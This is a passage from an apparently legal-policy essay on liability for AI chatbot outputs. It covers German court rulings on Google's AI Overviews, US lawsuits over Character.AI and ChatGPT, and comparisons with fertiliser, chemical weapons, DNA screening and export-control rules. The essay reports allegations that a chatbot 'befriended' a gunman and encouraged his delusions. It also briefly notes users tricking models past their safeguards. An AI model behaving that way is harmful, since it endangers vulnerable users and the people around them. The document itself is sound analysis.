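German law is much more lenient with ordinary search results. Under a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, a search company does not have to check the pages it lists. It must act only after someone alerts it to a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a search company usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so it cannot investigate what they wrote.

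Google wanted the same rule for AI Overviews, arguing that it only displayed other people's information without adopting it. The Munich judges held that the summaries were Google's own statements, because the model had reworded and reordered the results and only Google could influence how the model worked. Above all, the summaries contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The publisher could not have sued whoever wrote those pages over claims they had never made, so nobody would be liable for the claims unless Google was.

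The court also found that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply to the summaries. People can find their way around the internet with a list of links, so they do not need the summaries. Google can also check a summary against the pages it is based on without contacting anybody. The judges thought this duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but they did not have to decide because the publishers had complained.

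The court also rejected Google's other defences. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which can make the publisher liable even if readers could learn the truth from the article inside. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google also said its system no longer produced the disputed text, but the court thought similar text might return.

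Google told The Decoder that it designs its AI Overviews to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Google said it would appeal the German ruling, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026), and the ruling is not yet final.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a court in Berlin took nearly the opposite view. A perfume company had sued over search answers that named its brand and linked to shops selling cheaper imitations. The Decoder reported that the Berlin judges called the AI answers a "new search result format" and thought an average user would recognise them as a compilation from other websites. The outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning, because the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and the information really was on other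 sites, whereas in Munich the model had invented some of it. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that have moved in the same direction as Munich. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the matter.

The Munich ruling would help the victims of an attack less than its headline suggests. If a chatbot accurately summarises three web pages for a poisoner, its claims have a source, so the court's most important reason no longer applies. The remaining reasons are that the model composed the answer and the developer controls the model. The remedy was also mild, because the publishers had asked for an order to stop the statements, not for damages. A German court can issue such an order without finding that the company was careless.

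### Product or speech

The leading American case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, began with the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando had to consider whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is speech. Both questions would also come up in a suit by an attacker's victims, though *Garcia* is not itself a case of enabling harm, because nobody used the app to attack someone else.

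In the mushroom guide case, the Ninth Circuit had distinguished a physical book from the ideas in it. Conway drew a similar line inside the app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated it as a product where the claims arose from defects in its design, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". A claim about a missing age check would fall on the product side. A claim that an app should have refused to answer a question about explosives is harder to classify, because the victims would call the missing refusal a design defect and the developer would reply that their complaint is really about information.

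Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. Conway wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together" by a language model are speech, according to Legal Newsline. She was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage", but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output (AM 590 The Answer, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have*), so the constitutional defence remained open.

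Her doubts that chatbot output is speech drew strong criticism. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in a brief that she had failed to appreciate her decision's implications for free speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also disagreed with her. The most persuasive objection, which appears in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, is that a government could forbid chatbots to recognise more than two genders if the Constitution did not protect their output. That is a good reason to count the output as speech, but doing so would not necessarily make developers immune. *Hit Man* was speech too, and the families' suit against its publisher went ahead.

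Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no appeals court will review Conway's order. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, or that such suits might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

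Another American judge has ruled in a chatbot case without deciding what chatbot output is. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google, alleging that its Bard chatbot had spread false accusations of sexual assault about him. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge let the suit proceed under ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later, Claims Journal (2026) reported.

### Section 230 and generated text

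Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, so a developer that relies on it has to say who provided the model's output. One candidate is the user. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the Chamber of Progress, argued that a model's output depends entirely on the user's instructions (GZERO Media). This argument is strongest when a user dictates a libel and asks the model to polish it, and weak when he asks a one-line question and gets a page of instructions that he didn't supply.

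A developer might also argue that the information in a chatbot's answer came from the people who wrote the model's training text. According to an article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, this argument should fail if the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. The article borrows law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, yet can still be liable for defamation. The developer's argument is somewhat stronger for accurate instructions that are already online, but even then the model may have chosen and combined the facts itself.

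Legal experts told Fortune (2025) that it was unclear whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, and that in some cases it was unlikely to. The few rulings so far come from trial courts. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), victims of an investment scam alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI tools to make their advertisements. The federal court for northern California concluded that Section 230 would not shield Meta if its tools had "literally" generated the images and text, according to the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter. The judge gave the example of a scammer who asks for one advertisement promising enormous weekly returns and gets a series with slogans he never wrote. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the court assumed the allegations were true and that its decision does not bind other courts.

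In 2024 the same district court had ruled that X, formerly Twitter, kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The two rulings are consistent because a post remains the user's work even when software decides whether to remove it.

A developer's two main defences conflict. It has to argue that an answer is somebody else's information to use Section 230, but that the answer is its own speech to claim First Amendment protection for itself. It can avoid the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to do.

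### The shooting at Florida State University

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police arrested a student, Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty. State authorities later disclosed that Ikner had asked ChatGPT about the campus, firearms and media coverage of shootings.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed in the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. A spokesman defended the company with the library argument, saying that ChatGPT had given factual answers with information "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged anything illegal (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

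Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation in April 2026, and on 1 June the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes this as the first state suit against the company over its chatbot's alleged failings. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that many of those states' claims echoed earlier ones against Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

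OpenAI's defence looks strong for much of what Ikner allegedly asked. Any student can see when a campus is busy, and a model that tells someone this adds about as much to an attack as a box cutter does. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) adds that the questions did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. Fox 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* points out that it is also unclear how far, if at all, the answers influenced the gunman.

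Joshi's better argument is her suit's claim that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate, which does not depend on whether the information was hard to find. Her lawyer said in JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting* that the chatbot had "befriended" Ikner and encouraged his delusions. If the conversations support this, the public-information defence leaves much of the complaint unanswered, because no library book responds to a reader's state of mind. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Much depends on the transcripts and on whether a company "knows" what only its software has processed. The same question about knowledge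 makes it difficult to apply the explosives statute to a chatbot.

Florida's claim of aiding and abetting is probably harder to prove than Joshi's claim of negligence, at least if the state's courts follow *Taamneh*.

### Answers, refusals and lawful questions

A search engine leaves users to select and connect the facts themselves, and Judge Warren gave weight to that work in the hydrogen bomb case. A chatbot can do that work for users, adapt the result to their equipment, and suggest what to try next when they report a failure. A developer that runs its own model can also make it refuse a request, whereas a page stays online after a search company removes the link to it.

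A chatbot's refusal protects people only if the user cannot easily get the same help elsewhere. When the same help is easy to find, the developer has a good defence, and refusing would have changed little. That defence fails if the user needed the chatbot to get the help, because a refusal would then have worked. Experiments can measure how often a chatbot gives more help than a search, and the answer differs between requests for a campus timetable and requests about a chemical weapon.

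Liability could also lead developers to refuse lawful questions. GZERO Media reports that, after public criticism, many companies have already limited what their models will generate, in some cases ruling out political topics. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker expects rulings like Munich's to encourage overly restrictive moderation. The Munich judges were not convinced, because Google had offered no evidence that liability would make AI in search impossible. By then, Google's summaries were warning readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

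However, a company can correct a false claim about one publisher much more easily than it can recognise someone planning a murder among all the people who ask when a student cafeteria is busy. Refusing to answer all of them would inconvenience students and caterers and would hardly delay an attacker, who could walk past and look. A duty that applied only when a user had revealed a violent plan would affect far fewer people. But novelists and frightened relatives also describe violent plans, and company staff might have to read private conversations to tell them apart from attackers.

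Some users will disguise their plans or trick a model into answering. Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately bypassed them. This amounts to a negligence standard, and the developer would still have to guess what a jury would consider reasonable. Google's task in Munich is easier because the court listed eight claims about the publisher that Google must not repeat.

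## Explosive ingredients, toxic chemicals and synthetic DNA

Governments already write special rules for some useful goods because a few buyers could use them to kill many people. Fertiliser, chlorine and synthetic DNA are examples, though nearly all of their buyers are farmers, manufacturers and scientists who don't want to hurt anyone. Many of these rules put duties on suppliers but disrupt only a small part of the trade. Critics of AI liability tend to treat such duties as absurd.

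### Fertiliser

Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertilizer. It is also used in first-aid cold packs and in explosives for mining and construction, according to *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program (ANSP)*, a page from CISA, the US agency that protects infrastructure. In April 1995 it was the main explosive in the truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City.

The US government at first relied on voluntary reporting of ammonium nitrate thefts and other suspicious activity, under a scheme its explosives regulator developed with the fertiliser industry. Researchers also looked for a way to make the chemical inert, which would have removed the danger without burdening farmers, but did not find one. In MPR News' *U.S. wants ammonium nitrate regulations to fight terrorists* (2011), a spokeswoman for the industry's trade group said formal regulation had become necessary.

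In late 2007, Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. The department missed its 2008 deadline and published a draft rule, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, in August 2011. Anyone who wanted to buy or sell the chemical would have had to apply for a registration number, and the department would have screened each applicant. Newsday's *U.S. to propose ammonium nitrate regulations* adds that registered users would have had to keep records and report any theft or loss within 24 hours of discovering it.

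In 2015 Bennie Thompson, the congressman who wrote the original bill, asked the department to rewrite the draft because the market had changed so much, according to Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015). CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations* records that the department invited comments on a technical study in 2019, and at the end of 2020 the rule was still a proposal. Congress had ordered the rule and the industry supported it, so the delay does not show that people thought it absurd to regulate fertiliser sellers. But 13 years is a long time to work on a rule for one chemical that everybody agrees is dangerous, and AI models change much faster than fertiliser does.

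Some countries have gone further and banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser. Newsday lists Germany, Ireland, Colombia, the Philippines and China among them. A total ban denies the fertiliser to farmers as well as bombers, so the EU chose a more selective approach.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars the general public from buying, possessing or using certain ingredients for explosives above a set concentration. The draft regulation set the limit for ammonium nitrate at 16 percent nitrogen by weight, which corresponds to 45.7 percent ammonium nitrate, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2018)209* (2018). Farmers and other professionals can still buy stronger products for their work.

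For some ingredients, a member state may license members of the public to buy a stronger product, up to a second limit. The European Union reasoned that above that limit the danger outweighs the public's "negligible legitimate use", because a weaker product or a substitute does the same job.

When it drafted the regulation, the European Commission gave three criteria for deciding how to treat each ingredient:

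- how serious a threat it poses
- how much of it people trade
- whether there is a concentration at which it still does its lawful job but is much less likely to end up in a bomb

A concentration limit makes sense only if the answer to the last question is yes. The regulation sets no limit for some other ingredients, such as aluminium and magnesium powders. Shops may sell these to anyone but must report suspicious purchases, such as when a customer wants an unusual amount or cannot say what it is for. According to European Commission guidelines (2020), the regulation applies to the listed substances at any concentration, so a shop must also report a suspicious purchase of weak fertiliser. Businesses that buy restricted ingredients must state in writing how they will use them.

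Like Britain's rules for knife retailers, the regulation requires a shop to act on what it can find out at the time of the sale. It does not make the shop compensate the victims of a bomb.

### Chlorine and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to cover far more substances. Many industrial chemicals are poisonous, and an army could always invent a new one, so the treaty uses two methods.

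The Chemical Weapons Convention names chemicals in three lists, called schedules, and governments must check on the factories that make them. *Information About the Convention*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, calls this the industry verification regime. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that also has large industrial uses, is on one of the schedules.

The other method is the general purpose criterion, part of the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon. Under the text reproduced in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, every toxic chemical and precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) points out that a chemical does not have to be on a schedule to count.

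Without the exception for permitted purposes, this definition would outlaw much of the chemical industry. Chlorine shows how the exception works. German troops used it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915, but water companies disinfect drinking water with it, manufacturers make plastics from it, and it is on none of the schedules. A water company that keeps enough chlorine for a whole city has no chemical weapons, but if a militia steals a cylinder to release the gas in a crowded street, its contents become one. The quantity must also suit the purpose, so a school would have trouble justifying a tanker of chlorine for chemistry lessons.

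The treaty applies one rule to every toxic chemical, and the result depends on what people intend to use the chemical for. It can therefore treat like cases alike without exempting chlorine by name. This is a good answer to the claim that a broadly worded rule must either ban everything or make arbitrary exceptions.

But the criterion depends on what somebody intends to do with the chemical, so it helps supporters of AI liability less than it seems to. The American law on teaching bomb-making, section 842(p), also depends on intent, either the teacher's own or someone else's that the teacher knows about. A chlorine manufacturer that sells to a waterworks in good faith has not supplied a weapon, even if someone later steals the gas. The stricter duties on suppliers come mostly from the schedules, which cover a small part of the industry.

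### Made-to-order DNA

A biologist can order a piece of DNA online by sending a company its sequence, a string of letters standing for the molecule's building blocks, or nucleotides. The company then makes the molecule and ships it. Laboratories can also make DNA themselves with a benchtop synthesiser. Scientists can join such pieces into genes, or even the whole genome of a virus, so a company could unknowingly supply parts of a biological weapon.

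To screen an order, a company uses software to compare the sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous microbes or toxins. The company also confirms who the customer is and, if the software flags the order, asks for evidence of a legitimate use. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page on US health department guidance, lists the institution, the principal user, the end user and any third-party vendor as possible customers.

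On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy to replace its 2024 framework. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

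The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks it can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The government in effect regulates suppliers through their customers' grants, so the policy does not cover private buyers. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

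The 50-nucleotide threshold is the DNA trade's nearest equivalent to a concentration limit. The 2024 framework would have started at 200 nucleotides and moved to 50 in October 2026. A lower threshold catches more dangerous orders but also produces more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many short sequences with dangerous ones. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the policy (Wang, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order even shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. He still welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried that it covers only new benchtop machines, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.

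Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private customers, but neither had passed by mid-November. The Senate bill would also require suppliers to help detect orders that a customer has split between companies, with fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

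The companies that would have to comply are among those asking for a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Many of the largest DNA suppliers already screen voluntarily, according to the letter, published in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. They have to compete with firms that avoid the expense of screening, as the White House policy acknowledges.

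Britain published guidance on 8 October 2024 for all suppliers and users of synthetic DNA in the country, though it does not bind suppliers as a statute would. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* compares it with the American rules. Customers should say when an order contains a sequence of concern, and suppliers should verify each customer's identity and ask for updated details every 18 months. For DNA from some organisms, the customer must also prove they may legally have it.

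The EU had no common screening requirement as of July 2026, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. The Commission had proposed one in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. In June 2026 health ministers agreed on an accompanying directive, but Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reports that it deals with modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. An EU advisory committee, the EESC (2026), wants to go beyond screening and require a licence to receive dangerous products, as the EU does for the ingredients of illegal drugs.

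These safeguards must not get in the way of ordinary biology. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, while legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and easily. It also wants companies and governments to disclose little enough that an attacker cannot tell which suppliers might let an order through.

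### What could play the part of a concentration limit

These rules work because a supplier can check details such as the substance, its strength, the quantity or the buyer before handing over the goods. Most customers fall below the thresholds and hardly notice them. Each threshold also leaves a gap that an attacker might use, and regulators tolerate it because closing it would burden everyone else.

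An AI developer offers the same model to a student with biology homework and to a man who hopes to start an epidemic. A company that makes synthetic DNA also uses the same machines for every order, and it screens the orders without needing to decide whether the machines are dangerous. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can similarly use software to check each request and block the few that would help someone make a weapon.

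Chatbot requests are harder to screen than DNA orders, though. A DNA supplier can compare a sequence with known viruses and hold a doubtful order while it calls the customer. No database lists every dangerous question, and chatbot users expect an answer within seconds. Esvelt's worry about short pieces of DNA resembles the objection to SB 1047 about plans split into innocent-looking tasks. DNA suppliers can look for split orders by keeping and comparing records, but an AI company that did this would be storing and searching private conversations.

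A rule for the model itself would need some measure of the model's strength. Several laws use the amount of computation that went into training, but this is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. It would be better to measure uplift, meaning how much the model helps untrained people with dangerous tasks. A regulator could set a limit on uplift and impose no further duties on models below it. A developer whose model exceeded the limit could weaken it by leaving certain research out of the training data or by blocking some subjects. The developer could still offer the full version to customers it had verified, such as vaccine laboratories, just as farmers can buy the stronger fertiliser.

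Dilution is useful only if the weaker model still meets lawful users' needs. It mostly would in biology, because few people ever need to know how to make a virus more infectious, but it probably would not in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same skills as attackers. Preventing misuse in cybersecurity would have to depend mainly on customer checks and reports of suspicious behaviour, as it does for aluminium powder.

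A diluted model may not stay diluted if the developer publishes its weights, because other people can fine-tune it on whatever the developer left out. The new American policy addresses a similar problem with benchtop synthesisers by requiring that they run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use. Developers have no comparable lock for published weights. Downloaded models would also stay in use whatever a later law required, like the old synthesisers that worry Gronvall.

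DNA screening could also replace some rules for AI. A person who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot may still need to order DNA, and the supplier can stop him even if the developer did not. This supports Howard's preference for guarding laboratories and materials. It also helps explain why AI executives signed the letter, although they give up little by supporting a duty on another industry. If screening covered every supplier and worked well, developers would have a better case for lighter rules on biology.

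In late 2026 it did neither. NTI also wants NIST to test the screening software against sequences designed with AI, since a new sequence might work like a known toxin without resembling it closely enough for the software to flag it.

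## Export controls on encryption and AI model weights

American export control requires companies to get a licence before they send certain items to certain buyers abroad, and the government can punish a company that doesn't, even if nobody gets hurt. Officials have had to apply this system to books, to software and, for a few months in 2025, to AI models.

### Sorting chips from box cutters

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of dual-use goods. Its regulations cover nearly every American product, including box cutters. Most ordinary goods fall into a residual class called EAR99, which exporters can send almost anywhere without a licence. The main exceptions are embargoed countries, blacklisted buyers, and sales in which the exporter knows the goods will help make something like a chemical weapon.

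More sensitive goods appear on a control list, much of which the United States has agreed with about 40 other governments. Many entries set performance limits. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide, gives the limits for the most advanced chips, entry 3A090.a, as they stood in January 2025. The exporter of a data-centre chip would work through them like this:

1. Multiply the trillions of operations the chip performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The result is its total processing performance, or TPP. A chip that performs 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2,000.
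2. If the TPP is 4,800 or more, the entry covers the chip. This one falls short.
3. If the TPP is at least 1,600, divide it by the chip's area in square millimetres. The entry covers the chip if the answer is 5.92 or more. With an area of 800 square millimetres the answer is 2.5, and the chip escapes. With an area of 300 it is 6.7, and the exporter has a listed item.
4. Check the destination, the buyer and the use. Under the rules of late 2026, a listed chip normally needs no licence to go to a Japanese company in Tokyo, but it does need one to go to a Chinese company anywhere.

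The third step stops manufacturers from getting round the limit with many small, dense chips that are just as powerful when joined together.

Other entries cover parts "specially designed" for a listed product. The test first includes any part that is for use in or with the listed product, or whose developers gave it the properties responsible for the controlled performance. It then exempts screws, washers and springs, whatever they are for, and any part equivalent to one in an unlisted product already in production. A part is also exempt if the manufacturer's records show that it was developed for general use. A bolt in a military aircraft is therefore exempt, but a fuel pump made only for that aircraft is still controlled. The word "enabled" in SB 1047 was also too broad, and the bill's drafters tried to narrow it by adding "materially".

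The regulations do not cover published information or most published software. Something counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and the definition expressly mentions libraries. Under the mass-market exclusion, encryption products that shops sell freely from stock also get lighter treatment, provided that buyers can install them without much help and cannot easily change the encryption. Stricter controls would do little to keep these products from foreign spies, who could buy them in a shop.

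Export controls put duties on suppliers, yet for decades they have left libraries and box cutters almost entirely unregulated. This is evidence against the claim that any system of supplier duties must lead to absurd results. But neither exclusion depends on how dangerous the item is. The regulations exclude a published weapon recipe because officials cannot get it back and because restricting publication raises free-speech problems.

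### Code on paper and code on disk

Until 1996, the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks. American intelligence agencies did not want foreign governments and criminals to be able to hide their messages. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. An eavesdropper might have to try about a trillion keys to break 40-bit encryption, and about 3 × 10^26 times as many to break the 128-bit encryption that Americans could use at home. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's web browser in about eight days, using spare time on his colleagues' computers.

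Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, in 1991. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years over the unlicensed export of a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a printed book, which anyone could legally send abroad. For a later version, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages and rebuilt the program from them.

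Another engineer, Phil Karn, tested the distinction. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether its export controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included source code. Officials said the book was not covered. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and they told him the disk was a munition. He sued, and a federal judge upheld the decision in 1996.

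The officials treated the book and the disk differently because somebody who wanted to use the code in the book had to type it in without mistakes, while the disk was ready to use. Judge Warren gave weight to similar effort in the hydrogen bomb case. But a foreign intelligence service could easily have hired a typist, and by the mid-1990s a hobbyist could scan the pages. A rule based on effort makes sense only if the effort would stop somebody the government is worried about.

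Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he would need a licence. He sued in 1995, and four years later a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It found the licensing scheme an unconstitutional restraint on speech because the scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion, without firm deadlines or proper review by a court. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a way of making a computer do something.

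The full court withdrew the ruling later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the government relaxed the rules. People could post encryption source code online if they notified the government, and companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. In 2021 BIS dropped the notification requirement for code that uses standard methods.

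Opponents of AI controls point out that the export restrictions failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners, who could write their own, and left ordinary customers with weak products. In 2015, long after the rules had changed, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys, which attackers could exploit. Opponents argue that if the government could not contain a program that fitted in a book, it will not contain model weights either, and that trying to do so will again raise the question of free speech.

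Supporters reply that encryption mostly protects its users, so its spread made online banking and shopping safer. Nobody could say the same of a model that helped beginners make a biological weapon. Supporters can also point out that training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, whereas Bernstein needed only one computer. The withdrawn opinion was also deliberately limited to source code that people write and read, while model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads for the ideas in them. Supporters have the better constitutional argument, though a court might still protect the publication of weights for some other reason. Their point about chips holds only until a developer publishes the weights, because running or altering a model takes far less computing power than training it.

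### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the first American export controls on AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gave reasons similar to those behind SB 1047. It warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting they need to make weapons at low cost. The government also wanted to stay ahead of its rivals. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

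A new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), officials considered training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It is a rougher measure than a chip's TPP, which is based on the chip's own speed. Exporting the weights to any country would require a licence, which BIS would normally grant for 18 allies and partners and refuse for everywhere else. Companies from those 18 places could still keep weights in most other countries if they met strict security requirements. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis from the time, no existing model met the threshold.

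The entry did not cover published weights, or the weights of any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence. The first text of SB 1047, by contrast, did not let a developer excuse its model on the grounds that a rival model was equally dangerous.

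The reasoning was partly legal, since published software and technology are already outside the export regulations, as ArentFox Schiff explain. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also stated, at the end of its security guidelines for data centres, that nothing in them applied to the intentional publication of weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a critical post on LessWrong, quotes the officials' argument about marginal risk, which was that hostile buyers would have "no incentive to divert" a closed model weaker than one they could download. The officials also thought that the economic and social benefits of publication "currently" outweighed the risks. In 2024 the telecommunications agency NTIA had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and had advised the government to keep monitoring them, according to Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet.

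Under the exclusion, a company would have needed a licence to send its most powerful weights privately to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to post the same weights on the internet, where anyone could download them, including users in North Korea. Andy Thurai, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, called the exclusion "strange". Publishing a dangerous model does not make it safer, and as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, the developer can no longer control who uses it.

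The defenders' best answer is that the rule was mainly meant to prevent theft and quiet transfers, since a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model seldom wants to give it to its competitors. Controls on publication would also have done nothing about open models from China. This is reasonable, but it overlooks the difference between models that have been released and models that have not. Once a model is on thousands of computers, requiring an export licence for another copy achieves nothing, as with PGP, so it makes sense to exclude published information. The day before its release, however, a model is still as easy to control as any other company secret, and the exclusion lets the developer avoid the controls by publishing it.

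Some writers have therefore proposed rules that depend on what a developer has shown before publishing a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, suggests releasing weights in tiers according to demonstrated safety. But when Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, they found that only one had gone through all four kinds of evaluation they considered suitable for open weights. Most had gone through none. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that openness alone does not make a model ethical or lawful.

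Under any such rule, a developer waiting for approval might publish its weights later or not at all. Universities, public institutions and small companies would bear much of the loss. In a letter published in August, Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights let them build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices. For a model that gives little help with weapons, the rule would do more harm than good.

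### What the rules cover in late 2026

The model-weights rule never took full effect. Shortly before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The entry for weights stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No American export rule now singles out AI model weights. Unpublished weights, like box cutters, are still subject to the general restrictions on embargoed countries, blacklisted buyers and weapons programmes.

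The government still controls exports of advanced chips, though it has loosened some of the rules. Since January 2026 it has considered sales of certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 as an example. But Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports guidance from May confirming that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company receives them in another country.

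Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The chips themselves did not cross a border. Chinese companies were therefore free to rent chips they could not buy.

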